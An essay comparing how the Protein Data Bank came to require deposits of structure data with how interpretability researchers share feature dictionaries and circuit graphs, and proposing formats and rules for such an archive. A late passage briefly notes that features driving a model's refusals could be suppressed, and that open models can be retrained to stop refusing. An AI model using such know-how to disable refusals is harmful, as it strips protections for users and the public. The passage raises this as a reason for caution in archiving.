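# What repositories of interpretability results could borrow from the Protein Data Bank

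## Protein structures, feature dictionaries and circuit graphs

The Protein Data Bank (PDB) is the public archive where structural biologists worldwide deposit the three-dimensional structures of proteins and nucleic acids they have determined by experiment. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models, have begun to share their own results, including feature dictionaries, which break a model's internal activity into parts that a person can name, and circuit graphs, which trace how those parts combine to produce an output. They post both on websites such as Neuronpedia and Hugging Face, neither of which has the PDB's rules on deposition and checking. Whether those rules would suit dictionaries and graphs depends on how closely they resemble protein structures. All three are alike in at least one way, because they are interpretations fitted to measurements and can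 be wrong even when they fit well.

### How an X-ray structure is made

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a definite shape, and much of what the protein does depends on that shape. A light microscope cannot show the shape because neighbouring atoms lie only about 1.5 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and the wavelength of visible light is thousands of times longer. X-rays have a suitable wavelength, but no lens can focus them into an image of single atoms, so crystallographers record the pattern of scattered X-rays and compute the image from it.

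They first purify the protein and grow a crystal of it, in which a vast number of copies line up in a regular lattice. In an X-ray beam the copies scatter in step with one another in certain directions, and a detector records a pattern of thousands of spots. Software measures the brightness of each spot and turns it into an amplitude. Crystallographers call the processed measurements structure factors. Each spot corresponds to one wave of electron density running through the crystal, and adding up the waves gives the density ρ at any point r:

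ρ(r) = (1/V) Σ |F(h)| cos(2π h·r − φ(h))

Here V is the volume of the crystal's repeating unit, h labels a spot, |F(h)| is its amplitude, and φ(h) is its phase, meaning where the crests of that wave fall. The detector records only amplitudes, but the map also requires phases, so crystallographers have to get them indirectly. They can soak heavy atoms into the crystal and compare the patterns with and without them, tune the X-rays to one kind of atom, or take starting phases from a similar protein whose structure is already solved. The last method is now the most common, and it works because earlier structures are on file.

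The result is an electron density map, which shows in three dimensions where the electrons are. The crystallographer fits an atomic model, a list of atoms and their positions, into this map. In the 1950s this meant building a wire model at a scale of five centimetres to the ångström. Today a program does much of the building and nearly all of the next step, refinement, in which it shifts the atoms to bring the amplitudes calculated from the model closer to the measured ones. The program keeps bond lengths and angles near their known values, since these hardly vary from one protein to another. A better model gives better phases, which give a clearer map, and the crystallographer then repeats the fitting and refinement.

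Fitting an atomic model to an electron density map leaves a lot of room for error. At a resolution of about 1 Å, individual atoms are distinct in the map. At 3 Å, the chain looks more like a lumpy tube, and the crystallographer has to judge which lump is which amino acid. People have traced chains backwards, or one residue out of step. Flexible loops leave hardly any density. The phases used to calculate the map also come partly from the model, so the map tends to show whatever the crystallographer has already built into the model.

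Each atom in a protein model has three coordinates and usually a fourth number for how blurred it is, so a smallish protein of 2,000 atoms has 8,000 adjustable numbers. A typical crystal of it yields roughly 17,000 independent measurements at 2 Å resolution but only about 5,000 at 3 Å. With so many adjustable numbers relative to measurements, a program can improve the fit without making the model more accurate, which is why the PDB publishes quality measures with each entry.

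### The archive

The PDB dates from 1971, and a consortium of data centres, the Worldwide Protein Data Bank (wwPDB), has run it since 2003. The archive held 250,441 entries on 5 March 2026, according to wwPDB's *2026 News* (2026), and 253,091 on 6 May, according to the Japanese data centre, PDBj (2026). *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*, from the American centre, RCSB PDB, lists 20,974 new deposits in 2025, of which 53.1% came from X-ray crystallography, 45.3% from electron microscopy and most of the rest from nuclear magnetic resonance. In electron microscopy, researchers combine images of many frozen copies of a molecule into a map and then fit an atomic model to it. That last step, the most interpretive one, is much the same in crystallography. Most journals in the field will not publish a structure without a PDB identifier. PDBj counts more than 4.7 billion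 accesses to PDB data in 2025.

### Feature dictionaries

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token, it passes a long list of numbers, called activations, from layer to layer. Anyone who can run the model can record these activations exactly, but interpreting them is harder because a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated concepts. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) say this happens because a model probably has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons.

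A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo the crowding. It rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of a few items from a much longer list of learned features:

f = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activations by a matrix W_enc, adjusts them with the offsets b_dec and b_enc, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero and leaves none negative. The result, f, records how strongly each feature is active. The second line is the decoder, which approximates the original activations as x̂. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and f gives the amount of each direction to add. The feature dictionary is the set of these directions, together with the encoder that detects them.

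Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make x̂ close to x while keeping few features active. One common objective is to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

where ‖f‖₀ is the number of active features and λ sets the price of each. Early SAEs penalised the sum of the feature strengths instead. In a TopK SAE the designer fixes the number outright, and σ keeps only the K largest values. A JumpReLU SAE has a separate learned threshold for each feature and zeroes anything below it. For a sense of scale, the smallest dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release for Alibaba's Qwen models, rewrite 2,048 activations in terms of about 32,000 features, with a limit of 50 or 100 active at once.

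Conventions for encoding vary between dictionaries. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, subtract b_dec before the encoder during training, as in the equation above, but then fold it into the encoder's offset. Users of the released dictionaries therefore only need to compute σ(W_enc x + b_enc). If they subtract b_dec again, they will get wrong feature strengths, probably without an error message.

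A transcoder has the same two-part form as an SAE, but it predicts the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) from the MLP's input. Each layer of a language model contains an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which transforms the information at each token separately. The transcoder computes its prediction ŷ through sparse features, and training minimises ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖², where x is the MLP's input. A transcoder therefore approximates a computation, whereas an SAE describes what is present at one place in the model. A per-layer transcoder covers one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

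Training does not assign meanings to features. To find a feature's meaning, researchers run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages on which the feature is most active, and write a label or have a language model write one. For example, one Neuronpedia page shows feature 29,660 of a dictionary for layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Another Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, labelled it "mentions of the state of Texas". The evidence on the page comes from 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, about three million tokens. The dictionary is already an interpretation of the model, and the label adds a second. Hanna and colleagues say that how best to evaluate such labels is an open question.

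### A circuit graph for one prompt

Features on their own do not show how a model reaches an answer. The method for tracing that comes from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, who work at the AI company Anthropic. They swap the model's MLPs for transcoders and then, for one prompt, hold the attention patterns and certain scaling factors fixed at the values they took on that prompt. With those fixed, the effect of one feature on another becomes linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

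A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activity of the source and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. The edges arriving at a feature add up to its total input. Besides features, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens and for the likely output tokens, and error nodes for whatever part of each MLP's output the transcoders fail to reproduce. A full graph can have millions of edges, so software prunes it. With the default settings this typically removes nine nodes in ten at the cost of a fifth of the explained behaviour.

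With the error nodes in place, the replacement reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly, but only because the nodes supply whatever is missing, so the match is not evidence that the graph shows the right mechanism. Without them, the largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer test model gave the same next token as the original half the time, on prompts chosen to exclude easy predictions. They warn that the replacement may use different mechanisms from the original, and they test their graphs by changing features and observing the effects.

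The usual teaching example is the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma-2-2B completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised that pair of cities, or it could first work out the state. Hanna and colleagues built the graph for this prompt and found a group of Texas features between Dallas and Austin. They did the same for Oakland and found a California group. On the Dallas prompt, they then multiplied the Texas features by −4 and raised the California ones to ten times their original value. Austin's probability fell from 0.441 to 0.087, and Sacramento became the most likely answer at 0.303. The paper's text and its plot of these probabilities word the prompt differently, so anyone repeating the measurement would have to guess which version to use. Users can run the same kind of test on Neuronpedia's web page, where suppressing the "capital" step makes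 the model answer "Texas".

So the Texas step contributes to this model's answer, but Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint study by five organisations, also found shortcut paths straight from Dallas to Austin. They stress that a graph records what happened on one prompt and doesn't explain how the model stores capitals in general. They add that error nodes are often so common that they prevent researchers from tracing the important circuits.

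A circuit graph also depends on the choice of dictionary. Hanna and colleagues report using a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features, while a graph of the same prompt stored in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* uses Google DeepMind's per-layer transcoders. The same model and prompt can therefore have several graphs, and a graph is close to unusable without a record of which transcoders were used.

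### What researchers share, and where

Neuronpedia is the closest thing to a common collection. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it in 2023, and it is now open source, with support from Anthropic and several charitable funders. In late November 2026 Neuronpedia advertised more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and metadata. The PDB's archive was about 1.6 terabytes on 1 January 2026. Neuronpedia also advertised a search over 50 million features and other vectors, and its front page listed 37 releases covering more than 40 models, from GPT-2 Small to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Visitors can read a feature's page, try the feature on new text, or generate a circuit graph without writing code. They can also download the data in bulk.

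The dictionaries are large files of weights, and their makers mostly put them on Hugging Face, a general host for AI models and datasets. The page there for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* has a short description and instructions for loading a dictionary with SAELens, an open-source library. That release is probably the most thorough so far. It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with transcoders and with SAEs at three places per layer. Widths range from about 16,000 features to a million. Some dictionaries were also retrained from different random starts, so outsiders can see how much of a dictionary depends on chance. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters to produce the release.

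*Qwen-Scope* is narrower. It has 14 groups of SAEs for seven Qwen models, covering every layer but only at the residual stream (the running list of activations that passes from layer to layer). *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a set for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models and compares five open releases. Three of the five, Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and *Qwen-Scope*, were trained on proprietary text. Outsiders can run the open models on other text to collect new activations, but they cannot rebuild the data those SAEs were trained on.

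The main tool for circuit graphs is the circuit-tracer library. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced it together with a public interface on Neuronpedia, where users had generated more than 7,000 graphs by the time of the joint study. The library handled only a few models at first. According to Neuronpedia, it has worked with any model in Hugging Face's Transformers library since January 2026, though somebody still has to train the transcoders. When a user groups and names the nodes of a graph, the interface stores the groups and names in the page's web address. This makes the graph easy to share, but it leaves a long link as the only record of the user's interpretation.

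The kinds of object Neuronpedia hosts keep changing. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) introduced graphs with a new type of node for attention and a viewer for a specially trained OpenAI model, with a warning that the work was not yet fully validated. A month later, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) described a pair of models that work without a dictionary. One turns activations into English text and the other turns the text back into activations, which gives a score for how much the text preserved. Neuronpedia began with two such pairs, both trained by Anthropic, and accepts more from contributors. Lin and Chanin caution that these models can confabulate, producing incorrect explanations. By November, Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, was announcing pages for 8.6 million ordinary neurons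 in nine models and 1.3 million explanations from the community. A deposition format designed around SAEs in 2024 could not have accommodated most of these additions.

### How far the two fields correspond

The closest match is between refining a protein structure and training a feature dictionary. In both, a program adjusts many parameters to reduce a misfit with data, and it can reduce the misfit without making the result more accurate. However, refinement is constrained by bond lengths that chemists measured independently, whereas training is constrained by sparsity, a working assumption about how models represent concepts, which nobody has confirmed to the same standard.

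Crystallographic measurements and model activations are less alike. A crystal may take months to grow and may never grow again, so losing the structure factors can mean losing the evidence. Activations can be recomputed if the model's weights are public, so an archive could leave out most of the petabytes as long as it recorded exactly which model and text produced them. Outsiders cannot regenerate activations from closed models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic's researchers have also studied with circuit graphs. For them, as for crystallographers, lost data may be irreplaceable.

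The analogy is weakest in what the finished object represents. Atoms in a crystal have positions, which an atomic model gets right or wrong, but it is much less clear that a language model has one true list of features. Lindsey and colleagues give an example from arithmetic. Other researchers have evidence that models place numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, yet circuit graphs of the same task show a lookup table of particular sums. The transcoders may match the model's answers prompt by prompt and still fail to capture the geometry that produces them.

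| Structural biology | Interpretability | How close the pairing is |
|---|---|---|
| Protein in a crystal | AI model running on a chosen text | Loose: copies of an open model are identical and free to rerun |
| Structure factors | Activations | Loose: anyone can regenerate them if the weights are public, and no outsider can if they are not |
| Atomic model | Feature dictionary | Loose: one dictionary serves all prompts, and there may be no single correct one |
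| Atomic model | Circuit graph | Loose: both interpret one particular case, but a graph also inherits the faults of its transcoders |
| Refinement | Training of an SAE or transcoder | Fairly close: both reduce a misfit, though sparsity is a weaker constraint than chemistry |
| Density that the atomic model leaves unexplained | Reconstruction error and error nodes | Fairly close |

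## How deposition became compulsory, and who could require it here

The PDB opened in October 1971 with seven structures and no way to make anyone contribute more. Tom Koetzle, who took over the archive in 1973, wrote to protein crystallographers to tell them about it, and those who wanted to take part mailed in their atomic coordinates on punched cards or magnetic tape. By 2008 deposition was compulsory, and anyone depositing a new crystal structure also had to submit the measurements behind it. Much of the pressure for that change, which took decades, came from crystallographers themselves.

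### From a petition to a rule

In the 1980s many crystallographers came to believe that anyone who published a structure had a duty to share the data. *The data universe of structural biology* (Berman, Vallat and Lawson, 2020) describes how Richard Dickerson wrote to colleagues and journals to argue for this, while Fred Richards of Yale circulated a petition that almost 200 people signed. Several committees took up the question. The most influential belonged to the International Union of Crystallography (IUCr), which also publishes journals. The committee spent several years working out what a deposit should contain, and in 1989 the union recommended that authors deposit their coordinates in the PDB.

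The 1989 guidelines left structure factors optional and allowed authors to keep their deposits hidden for long periods. But they gave journals a policy to copy, and virtually every journal that publishes such structures eventually required deposition. *The Protein Data Bank archive as an open data resource* (Berman, Kleywegt and colleagues, 2014) reports that the first funder to require it was the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, a US government body, in the early 1990s.

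The next dispute was over hold periods. In 1997 the crystallographer Alexander Wlodawer proposed that the PDB release coordinates as soon as the paper appeared. Wlodawer (2007), in *Deposition of structural data redux*, recalls distinguished colleagues warning that compulsory deposition "will destroy structural biology as we know it". In 2000 the IUCr adopted the proposal for coordinates. It also required authors publishing in its own journals to deposit structure factors, but let them withhold these for another six months. The two major American funders of structural biology, the National Institutes of Health and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, adopted similar rules for coordinates. By 2007 prompt release of coordinates was routine, and the predicted damage had not occurred.

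### What authors kept back while they could

In January 2007 the PDB had structure factors, the experimental data, for 20,889 of its 29,541 X-ray entries at 2.70 Å resolution or better, or 71% (Joosten, Salzemann and colleagues, 2009, *PDB_REDO*). In 4,082 of those entries, the file did not show which measurements had been set aside to test the model, so nobody could properly recompute its R-free. Read and Kleywegt (2009, *Case-controlled structure validation*) applied a stricter test to the archive as of December 2007 and found usable data that agreed with the deposited model for 23,352 of 38,860 protein crystal structures, or 60%.

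Both totals include decades of old entries. The PDB only began to encourage deposits of diffraction data in 1998, according to *Ten rules for a structural bioinformatic analysis*. Wlodawer estimated that about 20% of the coordinate sets deposited since the start of 2000 had no structure factors or had them still on hold, which is a better guide to what authors were doing at the time.

It would matter a good deal if the fifth of models without data were also the worst, but these counts do not compare the quality of models with and without data. Wlodawer describes five entries for two transport proteins, MsbA and EmrE, that turned out to be seriously wrong, and none had structure factors on file. This is suggestive, but all five came from one laboratory, so they count for little more than a single observation. The missing data still did harm, because other crystallographers had no way to check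 the models, and the first of them stood for five years. Wlodawer thinks that with the data, they could have found the processing errors much sooner.

Authors also lost data through carelessness, and Wlodawer gives an example from his own work. In 1984 he and three colleagues published the first protein structure refined at a resolution of 1 Å. They deposited the coordinates but neglected to include the structure factors. Other researchers used the structure to develop new methods, and when they began asking for the missing measurements, the four discovered that none of them had kept a copy.

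The 2000 rule fell short because nobody enforced it consistently. Journals could refuse a paper, but Wlodawer calls their record "rather patchy". Funders could hardly track individual deposits, and the PDB accepted whatever people submitted. Wlodawer proposed that the PDB reject coordinates submitted without structure factors, and it soon did, starting on 1 February 2008 according to *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB*. The PDB also extended the principle to other methods. According to Gore, Sanz García and colleagues (2017) in *Validation of Structures in the Protein Data Bank*, it has required chemical shifts, basic measurements in nuclear magnetic resonance, since 2010 and electron microscopy maps since 2016.

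Compliance then became almost total. *Timely deposition of macromolecular structures is necessary for peer review* (Joosten, Soueidan and colleagues, 2013) reports that both model and data were available for 99.8% of the crystal structures submitted between 2011 and 2013. This is a large gain over Wlodawer's figure of about 80% for recent deposits, which is the fair comparison. Compliance probably rose because the check became part of the deposit process. Before 2008, an editor had to notice that a file was missing. Afterwards, an author without structure factors could not complete a deposit, and so could not get the identifier that the journal already asked for.

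Deposition of raw data is still voluntary, so it offers a rough comparison. Since 2012 electron microscopists have been able to put their original images in a public archive called EMPIAR, which the wwPDB encourages but does not require. By 2020, according to Berman, Vallat and Lawson, about 4% of the microscopy maps deposited since 2012 had images in EMPIAR. Raw images are bulky, so some of the gap between 4% and 99.8% must come from cost and effort. Even so, encouragement alone seems unlikely to fill an archive.

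### Before or after peer review

A compulsory deposit can still arrive too late to help a referee. Joosten and colleagues matched 69,026 PDB entries to 35,924 papers and compared the dates, allowing two days' grace. Few authors waited until their paper was accepted (3.4% in 2012), but many waited until after they had submitted it. The submission date was traceable for about half of the structures published that year, and authors had deposited roughly a third of these after submitting the manuscript. A quarter of the deposits made between submission and acceptance came in the last six days before acceptance. By then the referees had probably finished, and the editor may have been waiting for an identifier before accepting the paper.

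The habit varied enormously between journals. These are some of the larger differences for 2000–2012:

| Journal | Papers with known dates | Deposited after submission | Impact factor (2011) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *Molecular Cell* | 788 | 70% | 14.2 |
| *Nature* | 1,476 | 69% | 36.2 |
| *Cell* | 711 | 66% | 32.4 |
| *Bioorganic & Medicinal Chemistry Letters* | 1,299 | 56% | 2.5 |
| *Structure* | 2,045 | 40% | 6.3 |
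| *Acta Crystallographica D* | 2,310 | 24% | 12.6 |
| *Proteins* | 166 | 5% | 3.3 |

Joosten and colleagues conclude that high-impact journals are more tolerant of late deposits, perhaps because several groups are often racing to solve the same "hot" structure. Prestige doesn't fully explain the lateness, since a low-impact journal of drug chemistry did nearly as badly as *Cell*. *Proteins* told authors in a one-sentence policy to deposit coordinates and structure factors at submission, and hardly any of them were late. That result is encouraging for anyone drafting a rule, although it rests on only 166 papers.

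Authors delayed depositing because a new PDB entry could alert competitors, who might then rush out their own paper. Joosten and colleagues call this concern legitimate and say it has happened to them. They proposed that authors deposit early but reveal little. The PDB already let authors hide a protein's sequence until release, and authors had done so for about two thirds of the entries then awaiting release. Joosten and colleagues asked for an equally simple way to hide the title.

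The PDB's leaders did not object to any of this. In their reply, *Comment on Timely deposition of macromolecular structures is necessary for peer review*, Berman, Kleywegt and colleagues (2013) promised the title option for early 2014. They added that the wwPDB had written to the main journals in 2010, asking them to require a validation report with every manuscript. *Acta Crystallographica D* introduced such a rule that year, and the *Journal of Biological Chemistry* followed in 2012. The archive could decide what a deposit contained, but it had to ask the journals for help because only they could decide when a deposit had to arrive.

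In 2007 Wlodawer thought confidentiality made it unfeasible to show referees unpublished coordinates and structure factors. Since the start of 2022, three IUCr journals have required authors to upload the deposited files for review, in addition to the report. In *Submission of structural biology data for review purposes*, the editors, Baker, Bond and colleagues (2021), explain that they could always request the files, but asking caused delays and made it easier for poorly supported interpretations to get past review. They also report that the fear of competitors has eased substantially, because more groups now release structures before publication and computers can predict many structures accurately.

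### Who could require deposits of dictionaries and graphs

Interpretability is roughly where structural biology was in the 1970s. Researchers voluntarily share feature dictionaries and circuit graphs on sites whose owners welcome them. Crystallographers moved beyond voluntary sharing because three kinds of institution acted together. Journals controlled publication, a scientific union wrote a policy they could all adopt, and a single archive issued the identifiers. Interpretability has weaker versions of the journals and the archive, but nothing much like the union.

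Conferences are the closest equivalent to the journals. Most machine-learning researchers publish at a few large ones, such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and acceptance there counts heavily in an academic career. For its main track in 2025, NeurIPS asked authors in a checklist whether they had released their code and data, and they could answer no. It told reviewers not to reject a paper for that alone unless the release was central to its contribution, as with a new benchmark. In its separate track for datasets and benchmarks, NeurIPS required authors to make the data available on submission, with a machine-readable description. So a large conference can impose a deposition rule. Extending this one to any paper whose main claim rests on a new dictionary or graph would be a modest step.

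If one conference required deposition alone, researchers might take their papers to a venue that asks for less, a risk that *A crystallographic perspective on sharing data and knowledge* describes for journals. The IUCr reduced that risk in crystallography by supplying a common template. The organisers of the main machine-learning conferences would have to agree on a template, or researchers would have to write one for them. The second option is more realistic than it sounds, because Richards's field was small enough for a petition with 200 names to carry weight, and interpretability is also a small field, whose members review one another's papers.

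A more serious weakness of conferences is that much important work never passes through them. Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* on its own website, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 as a technical report and a set of files. A structural biologist in 1990 had few ways to get credit for a structure outside a journal, whereas an AI company can publish a long article on its site and have most of the field read it within days.

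Funders reach a different and smaller group. A charity or public agency could make deposition a condition of its grants, as the National Institute of General Medical Sciences did, and some charities already pay for Neuronpedia. This would cover academics and independent researchers, but not Google or Alibaba, which produced two of the biggest collections of dictionaries with their own money. Funders are also poor at checking, as Wlodawer observed, so the condition would work better if grantees had to list an archive's identifiers in their final report, which somebody at the funder could verify in a few minutes.

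Deposition of structure factors finally became universal when the PDB refused entries without them. This worked because the PDB was the only archive and authors needed its identifier to publish. Platforms that host interpretability results have less power to refuse. If Neuronpedia turned away a dictionary for lack of documentation, its makers could put the files on Hugging Face, which accepts models with hardly any description, and link to them from a blog post. But Neuronpedia offers a service that people want and already has an audience, which probably gives it enough influence to require small things, such as the exact version of the model and the source of the training text. It could ask for more once a conference or a funder had begun to require its identifiers.

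The laboratories that train the models hold the remaining power to require deposition, and for closed models they hold all of it. Nobody outside Anthropic can deposit a dictionary for Claude. Outsiders see the features and graphs that the company's researchers choose to publish. These examples are a reasonable way to explain a method but a poor basis for judging how often it works. A laboratory could commit to depositing the material behind every claim it publishes. Its competitors would benefit and might deposit nothing in return, which is a reason to expect several laboratories to make such commitments together or not at all.

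### Reasons for withholding

Crystallographers have already met some of the objections to compulsory deposition, most clearly the fear of being scooped. An interpretability archive could accept a deposit on the day the paper is submitted, record the date, and hide the deposit's contents until the paper appears. It would also have to hide the depositor's name, because the large machine-learning conferences conceal authors' identities from reviewers.

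A further hold after publication is harder to justify. Wlodawer argued that once a paper is out, releasing the data is unlikely to hurt its authors unless the data contain a problem that others could detect, which is the best reason for releasing them. The argument is a little weaker for feature dictionaries, because a dictionary with a million features can supply material for many papers, and a small group that spent its computing budget on one may reasonably want to write the first few itself. But six months, the compromise the IUCr reached in 2000, is a long time when a model can be out of date within a year. A hold of a few weeks might be tolerable. With a longer one, the dictionary would often come out after most people had stopped using the model.

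Commercial secrecy is harder to accommodate, because a company would still want to protect its secrets after a hold period ended. A feature's direction contains one number for each activation at that place in the model, so even a single direction reveals the width of the network. Feature labels and the passages they are based on might reveal what text the company trained on. A company can therefore have honest reasons for never releasing a dictionary of its best model.

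A partial deposit would help somewhat. For each graph in a paper, the company could deposit the prompt, the feature activities, the edge weights, the error nodes and the passages used to label each feature. Outsiders could then check the arithmetic, see how much of the computation the error nodes account for, and judge whether the labels fit the passages. The PDB also runs on partial deposits, requiring processed measurements but not raw images. However, the processed measurements, called structure factors, are enough to test an atomic model thoroughly, while a graph can't be tested that well without the AI model. Outsiders couldn't suppress a feature and watch the output change, which is the most informative check available, or try prompts of their own. To make those tests possible, the company would have to let referees run experiments through a restricted interface. The IUCr journals'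 2022 rule is a loose precedent, since it gives referees files on the understanding that they will use them only for review.

The PDB's disputes over deposition involved nothing closely similar to the risk of misuse. Anyone who can find the features that lead a model to refuse dangerous requests can try to suppress them, just as Hanna and colleagues suppressed the Texas features. Publishing such features adds fairly little risk for open models, because anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing. The risk is a better reason for caution with a closed model, particularly if its owner lets customers adjust features. Hold periods again help little, because the danger lasts as long as people use the model. An archive could restrict access to the few sensitive features and release the rest, but the public entry should state how many are missing, because depositors could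 otherwise hide embarrassing features by calling them sensitive.

No editor can require deposition for work that appears only as blog posts and company reports. Structural biologists have a similar problem with preprints, which authors post before any journal has asked for an identifier. So far they have relied on persuasion. In a letter on the website of Phenix, a suite of crystallography software, a structural biologist who signs as James invites colleagues to pledge to release their PDB files and supporting data with the preprint. Interpretability researchers could keep a similar pledge with little difficulty, at least for open models, but experience with voluntary deposition of structure factors suggests that a sizeable minority would not.

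Conferences could put indirect pressure on people who publish in blog posts by requiring an archive identifier for every dictionary a paper uses or introduces. Companies release dictionaries partly so that academics will build on them, and a dictionary missing from the archive would be harder to use in a conference paper. If a company did not deposit an openly licensed dictionary, outsiders could do so. The rule would not help with a closed model whose dictionary nobody outside the company has.

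## What each entry has to contain

Requiring deposits does little good if other researchers cannot use them. The PDB has had to decide how much of each experiment to keep, how to describe it in a form that software can read, and who should check it. Anyone building an archive of feature dictionaries and circuit graphs would face much the same decisions.

### From raw images to atomic model

An X-ray structure involves three kinds of data: the detector's raw images, the processed measurements (structure factors) and the atomic model. A description accompanies the model and covers the protein's sequence, its source organism, the experimental conditions and the programs used. The PDB requires the processed measurements, the model and the description. Gore and colleagues explain that it encourages but does not require authors to deposit the raw images in separate archives.

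Each step towards the model discards information. Processing keeps the spots and normally ignores the faint scattering between them, which shows where the crystal is disordered and how its atoms move together. *The science is in the data* (Helliwell, McMahon and colleagues, 2017) points out that processing can also miss a second crystal lattice. Software then usually merges the measurements of spots that the crystal's symmetry should make equal. If the crystallographer chose the wrong symmetry, nobody can fully undo the mistake from the merged measurements.

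Helliwell and colleagues give an example from small-molecule chemistry, in which one group had published a crystal structure of resveratrol with hydrogen bonds that appeared disordered. A second group suspected that the disorder was two distinct molecules laid on top of each other. Without the original images, they had to buy the compound, grow new crystals and repeat the experiment. They found a well-ordered structure whose repeating unit had twice the published volume.

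There is a good case for keeping raw images, and the main argument against it has been the cost of storage. Storage at first seemed prohibitively expensive, according to *Making your raw data available to the macromolecular crystallography community* (Kroon-Batenburg, 2023). The cost is still considerable in electron microscopy. EMPIAR, the archive for microscope images, held 3.23 petabytes for 1,426 entries in 2023. Its average entry, at about 2.3 terabytes, was larger than the whole PDB archive is now. X-ray images take up much less space, and by 2023 the largest specialist archive had more than 9,600 sets of them. But detectors keep getting faster, and Kroon-Batenburg warns that the newest X-ray sources may produce data too quickly for anyone to archive it all.

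Images are also hard to reuse without a good description. In *Raw diffraction data preservation and reuse*, Kroon-Batenburg, Helliwell and colleagues (2017) complain that detector manufacturers record the necessary details inconsistently, sometimes across their own products. SBGrid, a specialist archive, tests for this by running each new deposit through an automatic processing program. When the program fails, the cause is often a wrong value for the point where the X-ray beam met the detector, so one bad pair of coordinates can make many gigabytes of images unusable. Images with a sound description are very useful. In *Data publication with the structural biology data grid supports live analysis*, analysis of a pilot collection from the same archive matched or exceeded the quality of the published data.

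Kroon-Batenburg and colleagues favour depositing images more or less routinely, but leave open how to balance the cost against the benefit, which may be small for an easy structure. The PDB has settled for asking depositors who store their images elsewhere to provide a permanent identifier.

Electron microscopists made a similar choice about which data to require. *Community recommendations on cryoEM data archiving and validation* (Kleywegt, Adams and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2020 workshop where experts recommended that the archives require two "half-maps" with most entries. Each half-map comes from a separate half of the images, and the agreement between them shows how much detail is real. The experts wanted the archives to encourage, but not require, deposition of the particle images themselves. In effect, they chose the smallest layer of data that still allows a thorough test of the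 result. That is a sensible rule for interpretability too, although the layer it selects will differ between open and closed models.

### From punched cards to a data dictionary

For nearly thirty years the PDB distributed its files in a format based on the 80-column punched card. A program reading a file had to know what each column meant. Each chain of amino acids had a one-character name, so a file could hold only 62 chains (26 capital letters, 26 lowercase letters and ten digits), and atom numbers could go no higher than 99,999. The PDB split larger structures across several entries. Westbrook, Young and colleagues (2022) recount in *PDBx/mmCIF Ecosystem* that the outer shell of HIV would have needed 25 files with 25 separate identifiers.

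The replacement, PDBx/mmCIF, gives every value a name. The resolution of an X-ray structure, for instance, appears next to the name `_refine.ls_d_res_high`, and its position in the file doesn't matter. A separate document, the data dictionary, defines each name. The definition states whether the value must be a whole number, a decimal or text, what range it can fall in, and whether it is required. It can also link values, so that an atom cannot belong to a chain that the file doesn't list.

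Some fields accept only values from a fixed list, called a controlled vocabulary. For example, the experimental method has to be "X-RAY DIFFRACTION" or another approved term. If depositors could type what they liked, some would write "xray" and others "XRD", and a search for one would miss the rest. The dictionary can also set hard and soft limits on numbers. Soft limits are advisory, which is useful because an unusual value may be correct.

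A program called CifCheck compares a file with the dictionary and reports missing values, wrong types and broken links. Because the rules are in the dictionary, the PDB's staff can add a term without rewriting the program. They update the dictionary once or twice a month.

The format came into use slowly. A working group of the crystallographers' union began extending an earlier standard to proteins in 1990, and the union's committee approved the result in 1997. Burkhardt, Schneider and Ory (2006) still complained in *A Biocurator Perspective* that almost every program for handling structures required the old format. The PDB made the new one its master format in 2014 and began requiring it for X-ray deposits in 2019. By then the developers of the main crystallography programs were helping to govern the dictionary, and their software could write the files, so authors who used it did not have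 to learn the format.

Interpretability researchers could move much faster, because they rely on a few open-source libraries that already save settings automatically. Their bigger problem is that the objects they need to describe keep changing. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that the site's database schema was changing significantly from week to week before the release. A fixed format would go out of date almost at once. An expandable dictionary would work better, with common fields for the model and text and an extension for each kind of object. Structural biologists took this approach in 2018 for structures predicted by computer, reusing the PDB's definitions where they could and adding new ones for things like model confidence, according to *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)*.

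### What curators add

A file can satisfy every rule in the dictionary and still describe the wrong protein, so the PDB employs biocurators, scientists who examine each incoming entry. In 2006 it had 20 worldwide for an expected 7,000 deposits, or about 350 each. Burkhardt and colleagues, who worked at the American centre, write that biocurators routinely compare the protein's sequence with public databases, confirm that each small molecule has the shape its name implies, check whether the title fits the contents, and look at the structure on a screen.

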